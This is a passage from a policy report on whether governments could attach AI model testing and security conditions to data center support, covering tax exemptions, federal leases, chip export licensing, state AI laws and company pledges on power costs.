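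The companies' public promises covered local concerns. The companies set up an $80 million community fund, half of it from OpenAI, and SB Energy and SoftBank will invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. Nothing in the companies' announcement concerned how OpenAI secures or tests its models, though the lease could contain unannounced security terms.

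Nvidia, a private company, drove a harder bargain at the same site. SB Energy needed to borrow heavily, and lenders worried about what the buildings would be worth if OpenAI left. Nvidia agreed to cover part of any loss on the completed first phase, up to $105 billion. In exchange, it became the only chip supplier for that phase and took a stake in SB Energy. Hindustan Times reported that Nvidia expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips there as a result. The companies presumably accepted such expensive terms because they could not easily get a similar guarantee elsewhere.

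### The Texas pause

The Texas governor's pause on grid connections and environmental permits for data centers began in August 2026 and will last about four months if the state's audit finishes on time. Texas had attracted builders partly by letting them connect quickly, so the pause is an example of a state withholding something companies had counted on.

Pausing both grid connections and air permits is much stronger than pausing either one. A company that cannot connect to the grid can sometimes generate its own power, as the Abilene campus partly does with gas turbines. But large turbines need air permits, so pausing those permits would probably block this option.

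By the earlier estimate, a company with chips waiting would lose more than $3 billion per gigawatt over four months without power, well above the value of Texas's sales-tax exemption on the same hardware. A company that had not ordered its chips would lose very little, and one with sites in several states could build elsewhere first. The pause therefore costs companies that had already committed to Texas the most.

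To use the pause as leverage, the state would have to release projects early when their developers met a condition, such as passing an independent security review. The agencies would also need legal grounds to withhold approval on that basis. A grid operator can refuse a connection that threatens reliability, and an environmental agency can refuse a permit over pollution, but a developer denied either one for not testing its models would have a strong case in court.

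### When an approval can be traded

The value of a faster approval to a company is the time it saves compared with the company's best alternative. If a private site would be ready just as soon, a fast federal lease is worth nothing extra. Similarly, a developer that can install its own turbines in a year will not give up much to shorten a three-year wait for a grid connection, though it might give up something, since grid power is often cheaper and more reliable.

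General reforms may well be good policy, but they also leave officials with less to bargain with. When an agency exempts a whole class of data center work from lengthy environmental review, every company benefits without having to offer anything in return. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, POWER reported. If this shortens everyone's wait, a place near the front of the queue will be worth less.

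Governments keep some leverage where capacity is scarce. If a region can connect only 3 gigawatts of data centers a year and companies want 10, someone has to decide who goes first. Developers that accept outside evaluation could get priority, and the others would wait without losing any right they now have. Similarly, while states usually bid against each other for companies, several companies may bid for one good federal site. The Energy Department could then weigh their security and testing plans when choosing one, as it would have under Biden's order.

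If such a site saved a developer three months when its chips were ready, the time saved would be worth $2.5 billion per gigawatt, at about $10 billion per gigawatt a year. That would pay for evaluation and strong security many times over. It would not make up for a six-month delay in the developer's next model, which cost $3 billion in the earlier worked example. A 2-gigawatt site might cover that cost financially, but a developer that wants the site in order to stay ahead of its rivals would be giving up six months to gain three.

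## Whether developers could move their computing abroad

A developer that rejects the terms of a federal lease can build on private American land instead. It would go abroad only if a foreign site were better than an American one without federal help. The government has some control over that choice, because exporting advanced AI chips to about 45 countries requires an American license. But the requirement does not cover most close allies, and recent rules let most large American developers take chips to several of the covered countries, including the United Arab Emirates, without a license.

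### Leaving a state and leaving the country

A developer that moves a project to another state escapes the first state's conditions, and it needs no license to move its chips. A federal condition can still apply after such a move, depending on what it is attached to. A condition on federal expensing would apply to equipment anywhere in the country, while a term in the Portsmouth lease would bind only that site.

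Even then, a company could refuse the condition, stay where it was and deduct its equipment over several years. Moving abroad would not restore the tax benefit, because American law does not allow expensing for equipment used mainly abroad. The foreign site would need some other advantage, such as a grant or an earlier opening date.

The option of moving computing abroad matters more if Congress regulates developers whether or not they accept public support. Developers could avoid a law that covers only activity inside American data centers by training their models in another country, such as Norway. Moving would not exempt them from a law that covers every model sold in the United States, and few developers could afford to give up their American customers.

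### How export licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods. Its rules also cover many chips that are made with certain American technology but never enter the United States. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips. The rules also cover foreign-made servers that contain a controlled chip, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

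The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), a chip falls into the main controlled category if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it packs that performance into a small enough area. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000.

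The exporter applies for the license. Anyone who later sends the chips to another country, or transfers them within the same one, may also need a license, depending on the destination, the recipient and the use. In 2023, BIS required licenses for several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and the UAE. Its default was to approve most applications for countries not under an American arms embargo and refuse those for China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that companies based in China need a license wherever they put the chips.

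BIS can impose demanding conditions on the company that runs the data center. A 2024 program let data center operators in the Middle East apply for a general authorization to receive chips. Operators had to disclose their current and potential customers, report regularly and admit American inspectors, and their governments might also have to give assurances, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. BIS has since abolished the program, but its terms were much more intrusive than those of any state data center tax exemption described so far.

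### From a worldwide rule to deals with single countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the government announced a rule that would have limited how much computing American companies could take abroad. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended chip licensing to most of the world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq lists 18 allies that were generally exempt from the chip restrictions.

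According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an approved American company could get a single authorization to build data centers in most other countries, instead of applying each time. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States, so it could have moved some of its work abroad, but not most of it.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule that set the limit, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It instead bargained with individual governments, beginning with a technology agreement with the UAE that month. According to the White House, the UAE would also build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

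In November 2025, the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. People familiar with the talks would not describe the security terms, but said the wider agreements included safeguards against diverting technology to hostile countries. G42 had earlier promised to divest from the Chinese company Huawei, and the UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States.

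American companies also had to accept terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had met "very strict conditions" to use advanced chips in the UAE. This is some of the best evidence that a hyperscaler will accept demanding terms when it needs the government's permission.

The government then gave up much of this bargaining power in the UAE. Since July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has allowed eight American companies and their subsidiaries to receive advanced chips there without a license. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Meta, X.AI, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Apple. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until April 6, 2027. By then, they must either become American companies or apply to keep it.

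Anthropic is not on the list but can apply. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide each request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Officials weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). They could ask for a security or testing commitment during the review, though the published criteria do not mention how an applicant tests its models.

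### The 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap.

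An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That is the maximum output of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the company files a report.

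The rule also covers the data center's own customers. A license may be necessary if a data center rents to a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters must get information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center will not provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

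These duties can begin after the chips arrive. An operator that starts renting too much computing to Chinese companies needs authorization to continue, and operators that already did so have 90 days to get a license, according to National Law Review. BIS regulates the exporter and the operator directly and makes them find out who benefits, whereas a condition at Abilene would have to pass through two private contracts to reach OpenAI.

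Chip sellers can do something similar by contract. Before the rule came out, LaC News24 cited a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had asked data center customers to provide at least 51% of their services to clients outside China. The request applied only to future contracts.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority beyond exports to cover a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to obtain this power, which suggests it once thought it needed Congress to grant it.

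The same rule formally repealed the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights. It also extended license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), these requirements already covered roughly 40 other countries. American companies are exempt in the five new countries if BIS receives the required monthly reports.

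### The terms for China

Sales to China show how much the government can charge for an export license. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge them case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

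The exporter must also certify that its sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. It may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to American users. The buyer must prevent unauthorized remote use, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory tests samples before export, but only to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims.

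The US government has also sought a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from the weaker chips they could then sell there. In December, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, with the government receiving 25%. In January he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, to be charged when they entered the United States for testing on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge is an import tariff.

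Nvidia and AMD agreed to these payments because they could not legally make the sales without a license, whereas a developer that loses a sales-tax exemption can still build its data center. However, none of the January terms covers how anyone trains or tests a model, and the company that pays is a chip seller, not a frontier developer.

### Where American developers can build now

The table gives the position in December 2026 for an American developer that does not plan to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

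| Destination | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Most close allies, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom | No license |
| UAE | No license for the eight listed companies; others need a license or approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | No license, but monthly reports |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and others on the older list | A license |
| China and countries under an arms embargo | A license, which BIS usually refuses, except that it considers H200-class sales to China case by case |

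A developer that is allowed to build in another country still needs a site there. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's computing, but the gap is large, and most of China's share is closed to American developers.

The Gulf approvals are also small compared with Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 35,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts. The New Carlisle campus has almost fifteen times that capacity.

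In May 2025, OpenAI announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle and others, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The full site would match New Carlisle and equal about half the computing OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's planned campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, is eight times larger. OpenAI could train a model in Abu Dhabi once the site is finished, but it could not move most of its computing there.

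### The other costs of leaving

Cheap power abroad gives developers only a limited incentive to move. A 1-gigawatt site that pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States would save $2.6 billion over five years even if foreign power were free. If foreign power cost 12 cents, the developer would pay $2.6 billion more over the same period. That is more than the $1.8 billion it would lose without an exemption from a 6% sales tax on the hardware.

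The opening date matters more because waiting is expensive for a developer that has already bought its chips. A condition that takes effect immediately would therefore be hard to escape by moving abroad, but if Congress announced the condition three years ahead, developers could plan foreign campuses in time.

Developers would have little reason to move to Europe to avoid a testing requirement, because the European Union has its own. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they train them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the weights, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. A developer that sells in Europe already has these duties, so a similar American condition would add less to its costs and give it less reason to leave the United States.

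Other countries are also adding rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Data and staff would be smaller obstacles. A company can copy its training data over a network, although privacy and copyright law may limit which data it can use in some places. Its researchers can stay in California and run a training job in another country.

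Developers would find it harder to secure their models abroad. A foreign government could enter or seize the data centers holding the weights, and the developer would depend on local guards and technicians. A developer that left because it objected to American security terms might have to spend as much on security abroad, without federal help.

### Whether export controls make conditions harder to escape

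Export controls can strengthen a federal condition by making a move abroad less attractive. If BIS attached the same testing and security terms to chips for foreign sites, a developer could not avoid them by building in Abu Dhabi. The developer would also remain subject to American rules after the chips arrived, as the November rule shows. In the earlier acceptance model, this would reduce the value of the best rival offer, so the developer would accept more burdensome conditions.

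The controls currently do little of this, though, because they mainly aim to keep chips from Chinese companies. The government has also been promoting chip exports. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, and the UAE exemptions followed a year later. To use chip licenses against an uncooperative developer, officials would have to withdraw privileges they recently granted, disappointing the companies and the host governments.

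A developer can also move only part of its computing abroad, training its most advanced model at a foreign site and keeping its American campuses to answer users. The repeal of the control on model weights makes this easier, because that control would have required licenses to send some weights abroad. As with moves between states, only a condition covering every model the company trains would prevent this.

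A developer's threat to move its computing abroad is weak today against a condition that applies to only one federal site, because the developer could much more easily build elsewhere in the United States. The threat is more credible against a nationwide condition that takes effect several years from now, when sites like the one in Abu Dhabi may be large enough for a frontier training run.

### Making access to chips conditional

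Some proposals would use access to chips as the incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let companies accumulate the number of chips needed for frontier training only if they join a regulatory scheme. A company that refused would lose access to chips in those numbers, rather than only a discount on them.

The scheme would grow stricter in stages. At first, developers would notify the government before a large training run. Later, they would submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. They would also have to meet rising security standards for their model weights. Auditors would receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers used their chips, and could eventually inspect those centers. Independent testers would evaluate models, and regulators could in time block a release. Together these measures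 address nearly all the conduct at issue, and the power to approve each training run could even affect the pace of training.

Belfield would then extend the bargain to countries. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. If enough chip-producing countries took part, a developer could not escape regulation by moving abroad, because countries without adequate rules would not have those chips.

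The plan depends on chips remaining scarce and their production concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, and that frontier regulation could focus on five to ten large developers. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train good models with far less computing or spread their training across many smaller sites. China's chip industry could also supply countries that the agreement excluded.

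Under this report's definitions, such a scheme would be regulation rather than public support. Chipmakers, not the government, supply the chips, and a license only lifts a ban that the government imposed. Officials can still favor particular companies within a licensing system, as they did when they exempted eight named companies in the UAE, and they could reserve such treatment for developers that accept outside evaluation. But the export control law that BIS relies on covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, according to the Federal Register. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to withhold chips from a data center in Indiana.

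## Local bodies give the support while national bodies oversee AI safety

Most support for American data centers comes from counties and states, whose officials deal with taxes, jobs and electricity. The public bodies that can test advanced AI models belong to national governments and have almost no say over that support. If a tax break came with a safety condition, county and state officials would therefore have to judge AI safety, which is outside their work, or find someone who could judge it for them.

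### What the granting bodies know and ask for

| Body | What it controls | Its main job | What it knows | What it usually asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County or city council, local development authority | Property-tax abatements and zoning | Local services and growth | The site and tax base, but not always the final user | Jobs, investment, money for schools |
| State revenue department | Exemption certificates and refunds | Collecting tax | Purchases that companies report | Proof that a purchase qualifies |
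| State development agency | Certification and agreements with companies | Attracting investment | Planned spending, hiring and power use | Investment, jobs and minimum pay |
| Utility commission | Electricity rates and new power plants | Reliable power at fair prices | Expected demand and the cost of meeting it | Long contracts, deposits and exit fees |

Some of these officials have very little to decide. Washington State's revenue department issues only six exemption certificates for rural data centers and six for urban ones, in the order companies apply, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*, which compares Illinois with rival states.

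Development agencies have more discretion but little reason to risk losing a project over model testing. *Louisiana Leading the Next Generation of Data Centers*, from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, advertises $81.6 billion of investment and more than 2,025 direct jobs, and stresses that local governments keep control of land use.

Officials also struggle to measure things well within their field. Louisiana's revenue department could not estimate the cost of its data center exemption, and WBAA reported that Indiana has no standard statewide account of the new revenue from its exempt projects. Such agencies would find it much harder to tell whether a developer had tested a model properly.

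### The new terms in Louisiana and Washington

In October 2026, Louisiana made its sales-tax exemption invitation-only and required companies to file a detailed attestation. The attestation covers eight areas set out in a June executive order, the Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Louisiana Ratepayer and Community Protection Initiative Criteria for LED Certifications*. Companies must commit to paying for the power plants and lines they need, strengthening the grid, training workers, adding to local tax bases, using resources efficiently, supporting community groups, helping local start-ups and accounting for their promises.

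None of the eight areas concerns the safety or security of AI models. The order treats AI mainly as an industry to attract and a skill to teach. It directs the development agency to consult the utility commission, environmental officials, universities and others, but none of them is responsible for evaluating models.

Even the familiar terms of support are loosely defined. Louisiana's data center tax break has a 17-page application on how companies will measure their performance and fix shortcomings, but the application sets no uniform financial penalties or reporting schedule, according to *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026). KPEL found it unclear how officials would decide whether a company had met the criteria.

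Louisiana could probably add stricter terms, such as security or testing requirements, without a new law. The Louisiana Legislature's *Exemptions; data center facility equipment*, which created the tax break, lets the agency add "any additional conditions that it deems appropriate" to its agreement with a company. If the company breaks the agreement, the state can end it, and state and local authorities can collect the tax. However, a company might argue that legislators meant only conditions related to economic development.

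Washington's governor is moving away from conditions altogether. His plan would end the last exemption for new facilities and impose the power, water and disclosure rules described earlier. It would also bar public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about projects, Robinson reported. None of these terms concerns AI models either.

Ending the exemption would raise a little over $25 million a year statewide, according to the Washington Governor's Office (*Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). That is less than the $30 million a year that outside evaluation of one developer cost in the earlier worked example, so Washington would give up very little leverage over frontier developers.

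Much of the plan builds on the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026), which failed in the last session. Its stated priorities were affordability, grid reliability, transparency and environmental protection. Under the bill, utilities would normally have required data centers of 20 megawatts or more to sign contracts of at least ten years, provide collateral and reduce their power use in an energy emergency.

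The bill also required a company seeking a grid connection to disclose whether it had made a similar request elsewhere that might lead it to withdraw. Officials would then know something about the company's alternatives, which they seldom do when they bargain. The bill's sponsor plans to bring back a broader version in 2027 and wants data centers to pay for the staff who regulate them, according to KNKX's *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026). A state could pay for AI expertise in the same way.

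### How local governments use their bargaining power

Local governments have become more willing to refuse data centers. Indiana Public Media counted moratoria or bans in 36 of Indiana's 92 counties. WBAA reported that more than half of the counties had some kind of restriction, a broader measure. Ford's *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?* reports moratoria in Seattle, Spokane and several Washington counties.

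Justin Ross, a public finance economist at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that many officials did not understand their bargaining power when data centers first arrived. He said officials can refuse a tax abatement and still ask for more now that demand for AI has grown and fewer counties accept data centers.

So far, local bodies have mostly asked for money. Kokomo refused any local tax abatement, and the city of La Porte improved its agreement with Microsoft. The company was originally going to pay $100 million over 40 years instead of property tax, but it will now pay the tax in full, with 15% going directly to local schools.

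State legislator Ed Soliday proposed that data centers also give local governments 1% of what they save in sales tax on future equipment, News From The States reported. A company that buys $5 billion of equipment every five years saves $350 million through the exemption and would give local governments $3.5 million.

Local governments have good reason to ask for cash. In Indiana, for example, a recent state tax law will cost cities and counties more than $1.4 billion in property tax revenue by the end of 2028. A moratorium is also a poor way to influence a particular developer, because the county has nothing to offer the developer until it is willing to make an exception.

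### The national bodies that test models

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and write guidance on measuring and securing AI systems. Developers take part by agreement, and CAISI has no general power to make them submit a model or to stop a release. It also does not decide who gets a data center tax break.

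The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and also relies on agreements with developers. It began with £100 million of public money, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also runs Britain's AI Growth Zones, where data centers get help with planning and power connections. But the ministry chooses zones mainly for their land and power, not for how the data centers' future users test their models.

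In the United States, the Commerce Department comes closest to combining financial support with AI safety oversight. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits told the commerce secretary to start an initiative to fund large projects, possibly through loans, guarantees or grants. The secretary could ask CAISI to review a developer before approving this support. The order does not call for such a review, but adding one would not require a new agency.

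### Why a state might prefer a law

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

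New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, so New York is building some of the expertise that its county development agencies lack. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to the developers themselves.

In Illinois, a safety law can reach more AI developers than a safety condition on the state's data center tax exemption. By the end of 2025, the state had approved 34 projects for the exemption, most with planned investments of $250 million to $290 million. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity estimated that the largest, an $800 million project in DeKalb, would save $50 million in tax. A condition on these exemptions would mainly reach companies that run ordinary data centers. A law can cover a developer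 that sells its models in the state but has no data center there, and the state doesn't have to waive any tax to get the developer to comply.

However, losing an exemption can be a much larger penalty than a fine under SB 53, which is limited to $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, a developer that broke a condition could lose a $420 million exemption. A condition could also require more than SB 53, which makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model but does not require developers to use any.

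So far, Illinois has kept data center exemptions separate from model safety. Its governor paused new exemptions on July 1, 2026, while he works with legislators on linking future ones to affordability, natural resources and responsible growth.

### Federal money against state AI laws

The federal government has used its own funds to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous. As far as federal law allowed, states with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states had paid to build networks from the $42.5 billion that Congress provided for broadband in 2021. He also told other agencies to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to pass or enforce such laws.

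A few months earlier, in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar provision from the budget bill, one that tied broadband money to a pause on state AI laws.

The acceptance rule that applies to companies also applies to a state that receives federal money. New York's entire broadband allocation was about $665 million, roughly 0.3% of one year's state budget, and only the leftover part was at risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. She had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, but the federal threat evidently did not persuade her to drop the bill.

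The threat could also be challenged in court. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants if the terms are clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. Here, the president was adding a condition that Congress had not written, and rural internet cables have little to do with AI safety reports.

This pressure might make conditions on tax breaks more attractive to states. The order called for a bill that would override state AI laws but leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure. A state might argue that its tax break falls under this exception. Courts could still treat a testing condition as AI regulation. In 1986, the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate a subject that Congress had reserved for federal law.

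### A state exemption that requires an evaluator's certificate

A state could keep its exemption and require a certificate from someone who can evaluate models. Illinois already does this for buildings. Within two years of opening, a data center must be carbon neutral or meet an approved outside standard, such as LEED or Energy Star. An independent accountant also checks its investment and jobs. State officials therefore don't need to inspect cooling equipment or audit payroll themselves.

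In Louisiana, one agency also relies on another's judgment. The state's utility commission can use a faster process to approve power plants only if the development agency verifies the project's power needs in writing, States Newsroom reported.

The legal changes needed would vary by state. Louisiana could probably use its existing power to add conditions. Once Illinois reopens its program, its department can add any provision it considers necessary to an agreement. Washington would need a new statute, because its revenue department has no comparable freedom to set terms. The condition would also have to cover a developer that rents from the company claiming the exemption. Illinois has partly addressed this by issuing 91 exemption certificates to tenants as well as 34 to operators.

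Finding an evaluator would be harder. A state cannot order CAISI to test a model or issue a certificate, and the Commerce Department is unlikely to offer this help while the White House is pressing states to drop AI laws. A state could approve private evaluators instead, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them. The state could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators itself and collecting their fees from developers.

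AI models also have no agreed pass mark comparable to a green-building standard. At first, a certificate could show only that evaluators had enough time and access, and that the developer had answered their findings. Each major model would need a certificate before release. Illinois's two-year grace period would be too long, because a developer might release several models in that time.

Evaluating the models need not take a large staff. If eight developers each released four major models a year, and each evaluation took eight people six weeks, the work would take 1,536 person-weeks, or about 33 full-time evaluators working 46 weeks a year. They would also need managers, computing and security staff. The state itself might need only one or two people to check certificates, and other states could accept the same certificates.

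### A federal condition on expensing

Congress could instead let companies expense AI servers only if CAISI had certified the models trained or run on them. The tax code already has a similar arrangement. Owners who restore historic buildings can claim a 20% tax credit, but the National Park Service must certify the work because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is not qualified to judge it.

By the earlier estimate, expensing would be worth about $780 million on the hardware in a one-gigawatt site, far more than evaluation would cost. But the company that claims the deduction, such as Amazon or Oracle, is often not the one that trains the models. Congress would have to require the hardware's owner to collect a certificate from every customer that rented more than a set amount of computing, and let the IRS recover the tax if a certificate turned out to be false.

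CAISI would need a legal duty to issue certificates, a steady budget and a way for companies to appeal. A refusal could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so disputes would end up in court. Developers that now share information voluntarily might share less once CAISI's findings could raise their own taxes or their landlords' taxes. The IRS would need fewer specialists, who would mainly match certificates with deductions.

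Finding the votes would be harder than finding the staff. The Senate can pass budget measures by simple majority, but its rules let members strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. A safety condition would raise almost no money if everyone complied, so it would probably need 60 votes. With 60 votes, Congress could directly require every frontier developer to have its models tested.

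## What companies did when governments attached conditions or applied pressure

No frontier developer seems to have faced a clear choice between making a costly change to how it trains its models and going without public support. President Trump revoked Biden's terms for federal land before any company had to accept them, and talk of a government backstop for OpenAI ended before anyone proposed conditions. The closest evidence comes from cases where the support went to chip makers, the government asked for something other than safety, or the companies acted with no support at stake.

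### The CHIPS Act awards and the Intel stake

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States. In November 2024, the department awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion, or about 9% of the nearly $90 billion that Intel expected to invest in the country by 2030. Virginia's sales-tax exemption, by comparison, is worth about 4% of what data center operators invest there.

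The department's terms were also much tougher than those of a typical data center tax break. With limited exceptions, recipients could not expand chipmaking in China for ten years, and the department could take back the whole award if they did. Recipients could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Companies that received more than $150 million had to arrange child care for their workers and share part of any profits far above their forecasts. The department paid in installments as each company met its milestones.

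Intel, Micron, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC all accepted CHIPS Act awards. The limit on expanding in China may have constrained Intel, since Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the company had considered making more silicon wafers there until White House officials objected. But the award did not keep Intel on schedule, and in February 2025 the company postponed its first Ohio factory by about five years. Tying payments to milestones gave taxpayers some protection, because the Commerce Department had paid Intel only $2.2 billion by then.

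In August 2025, the Trump administration replaced much of this bargain with an ownership stake. The government bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS money and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel had lost $18.8 billion the year before and needed cash. Trump had also publicly called for its chief executive to resign two weeks earlier.

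According to Intel's announcement, the government dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. An amended contract also removed the project milestones. The limits on buybacks and expansion in China, which Congress had written into the law, stayed in place. The department had added the profit-sharing terms itself. If a later administration wanted something else more, it could likewise remove a safety condition that an agency had written into a contract.

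TSMC was highly profitable, so it had less reason to give up shares. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC executives had discussed returning the company's subsidy if the government asked for a stake, though officials said they did not plan to ask. Intel and TSMC fit the pattern described earlier, in which a company short of money will accept terms that a richer one would refuse, but neither trains frontier models.

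### The pledge to pay for power

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), aimed at stopping their data centers from raising household electricity bills. The companies promised to build, bring or buy enough new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also promised to negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them whether or not they used the power. Finally, they agreed to train and hire local workers and, where possible, to share backup generation during shortages.

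The companies got no public support in return for the pledge. The official proclamation, the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains no penalty for breaking the pledge and offers no money, tax relief or permits for keeping it. But the companies needed communities to keep accepting data centers. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects in 2025, worth $156 billion in potential investment.

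Paying for power is cheap compared with losing a site. Electricity for a gigawatt campus costs roughly $530 million a year. If the pledge raised that bill by half, the company would pay about $265 million more a year. By the earlier estimate, a delay of about ten days would cost a company with chips waiting the same amount.

Some companies had made similar promises before the pledge. Microsoft did so on January 13 in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic, which is not on the list of signatories, followed in February (Plautz, 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*). These promises do not prove that companies would have acted without pressure, because Trump had already said that the White House was working with technology companies to make them "pay their own way" (E&E News, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*).

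Renting data center space complicates such commitments. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic commits to paying for all the grid upgrades needed by data centers it develops with partners for its own use. For space it leases in existing data centers, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

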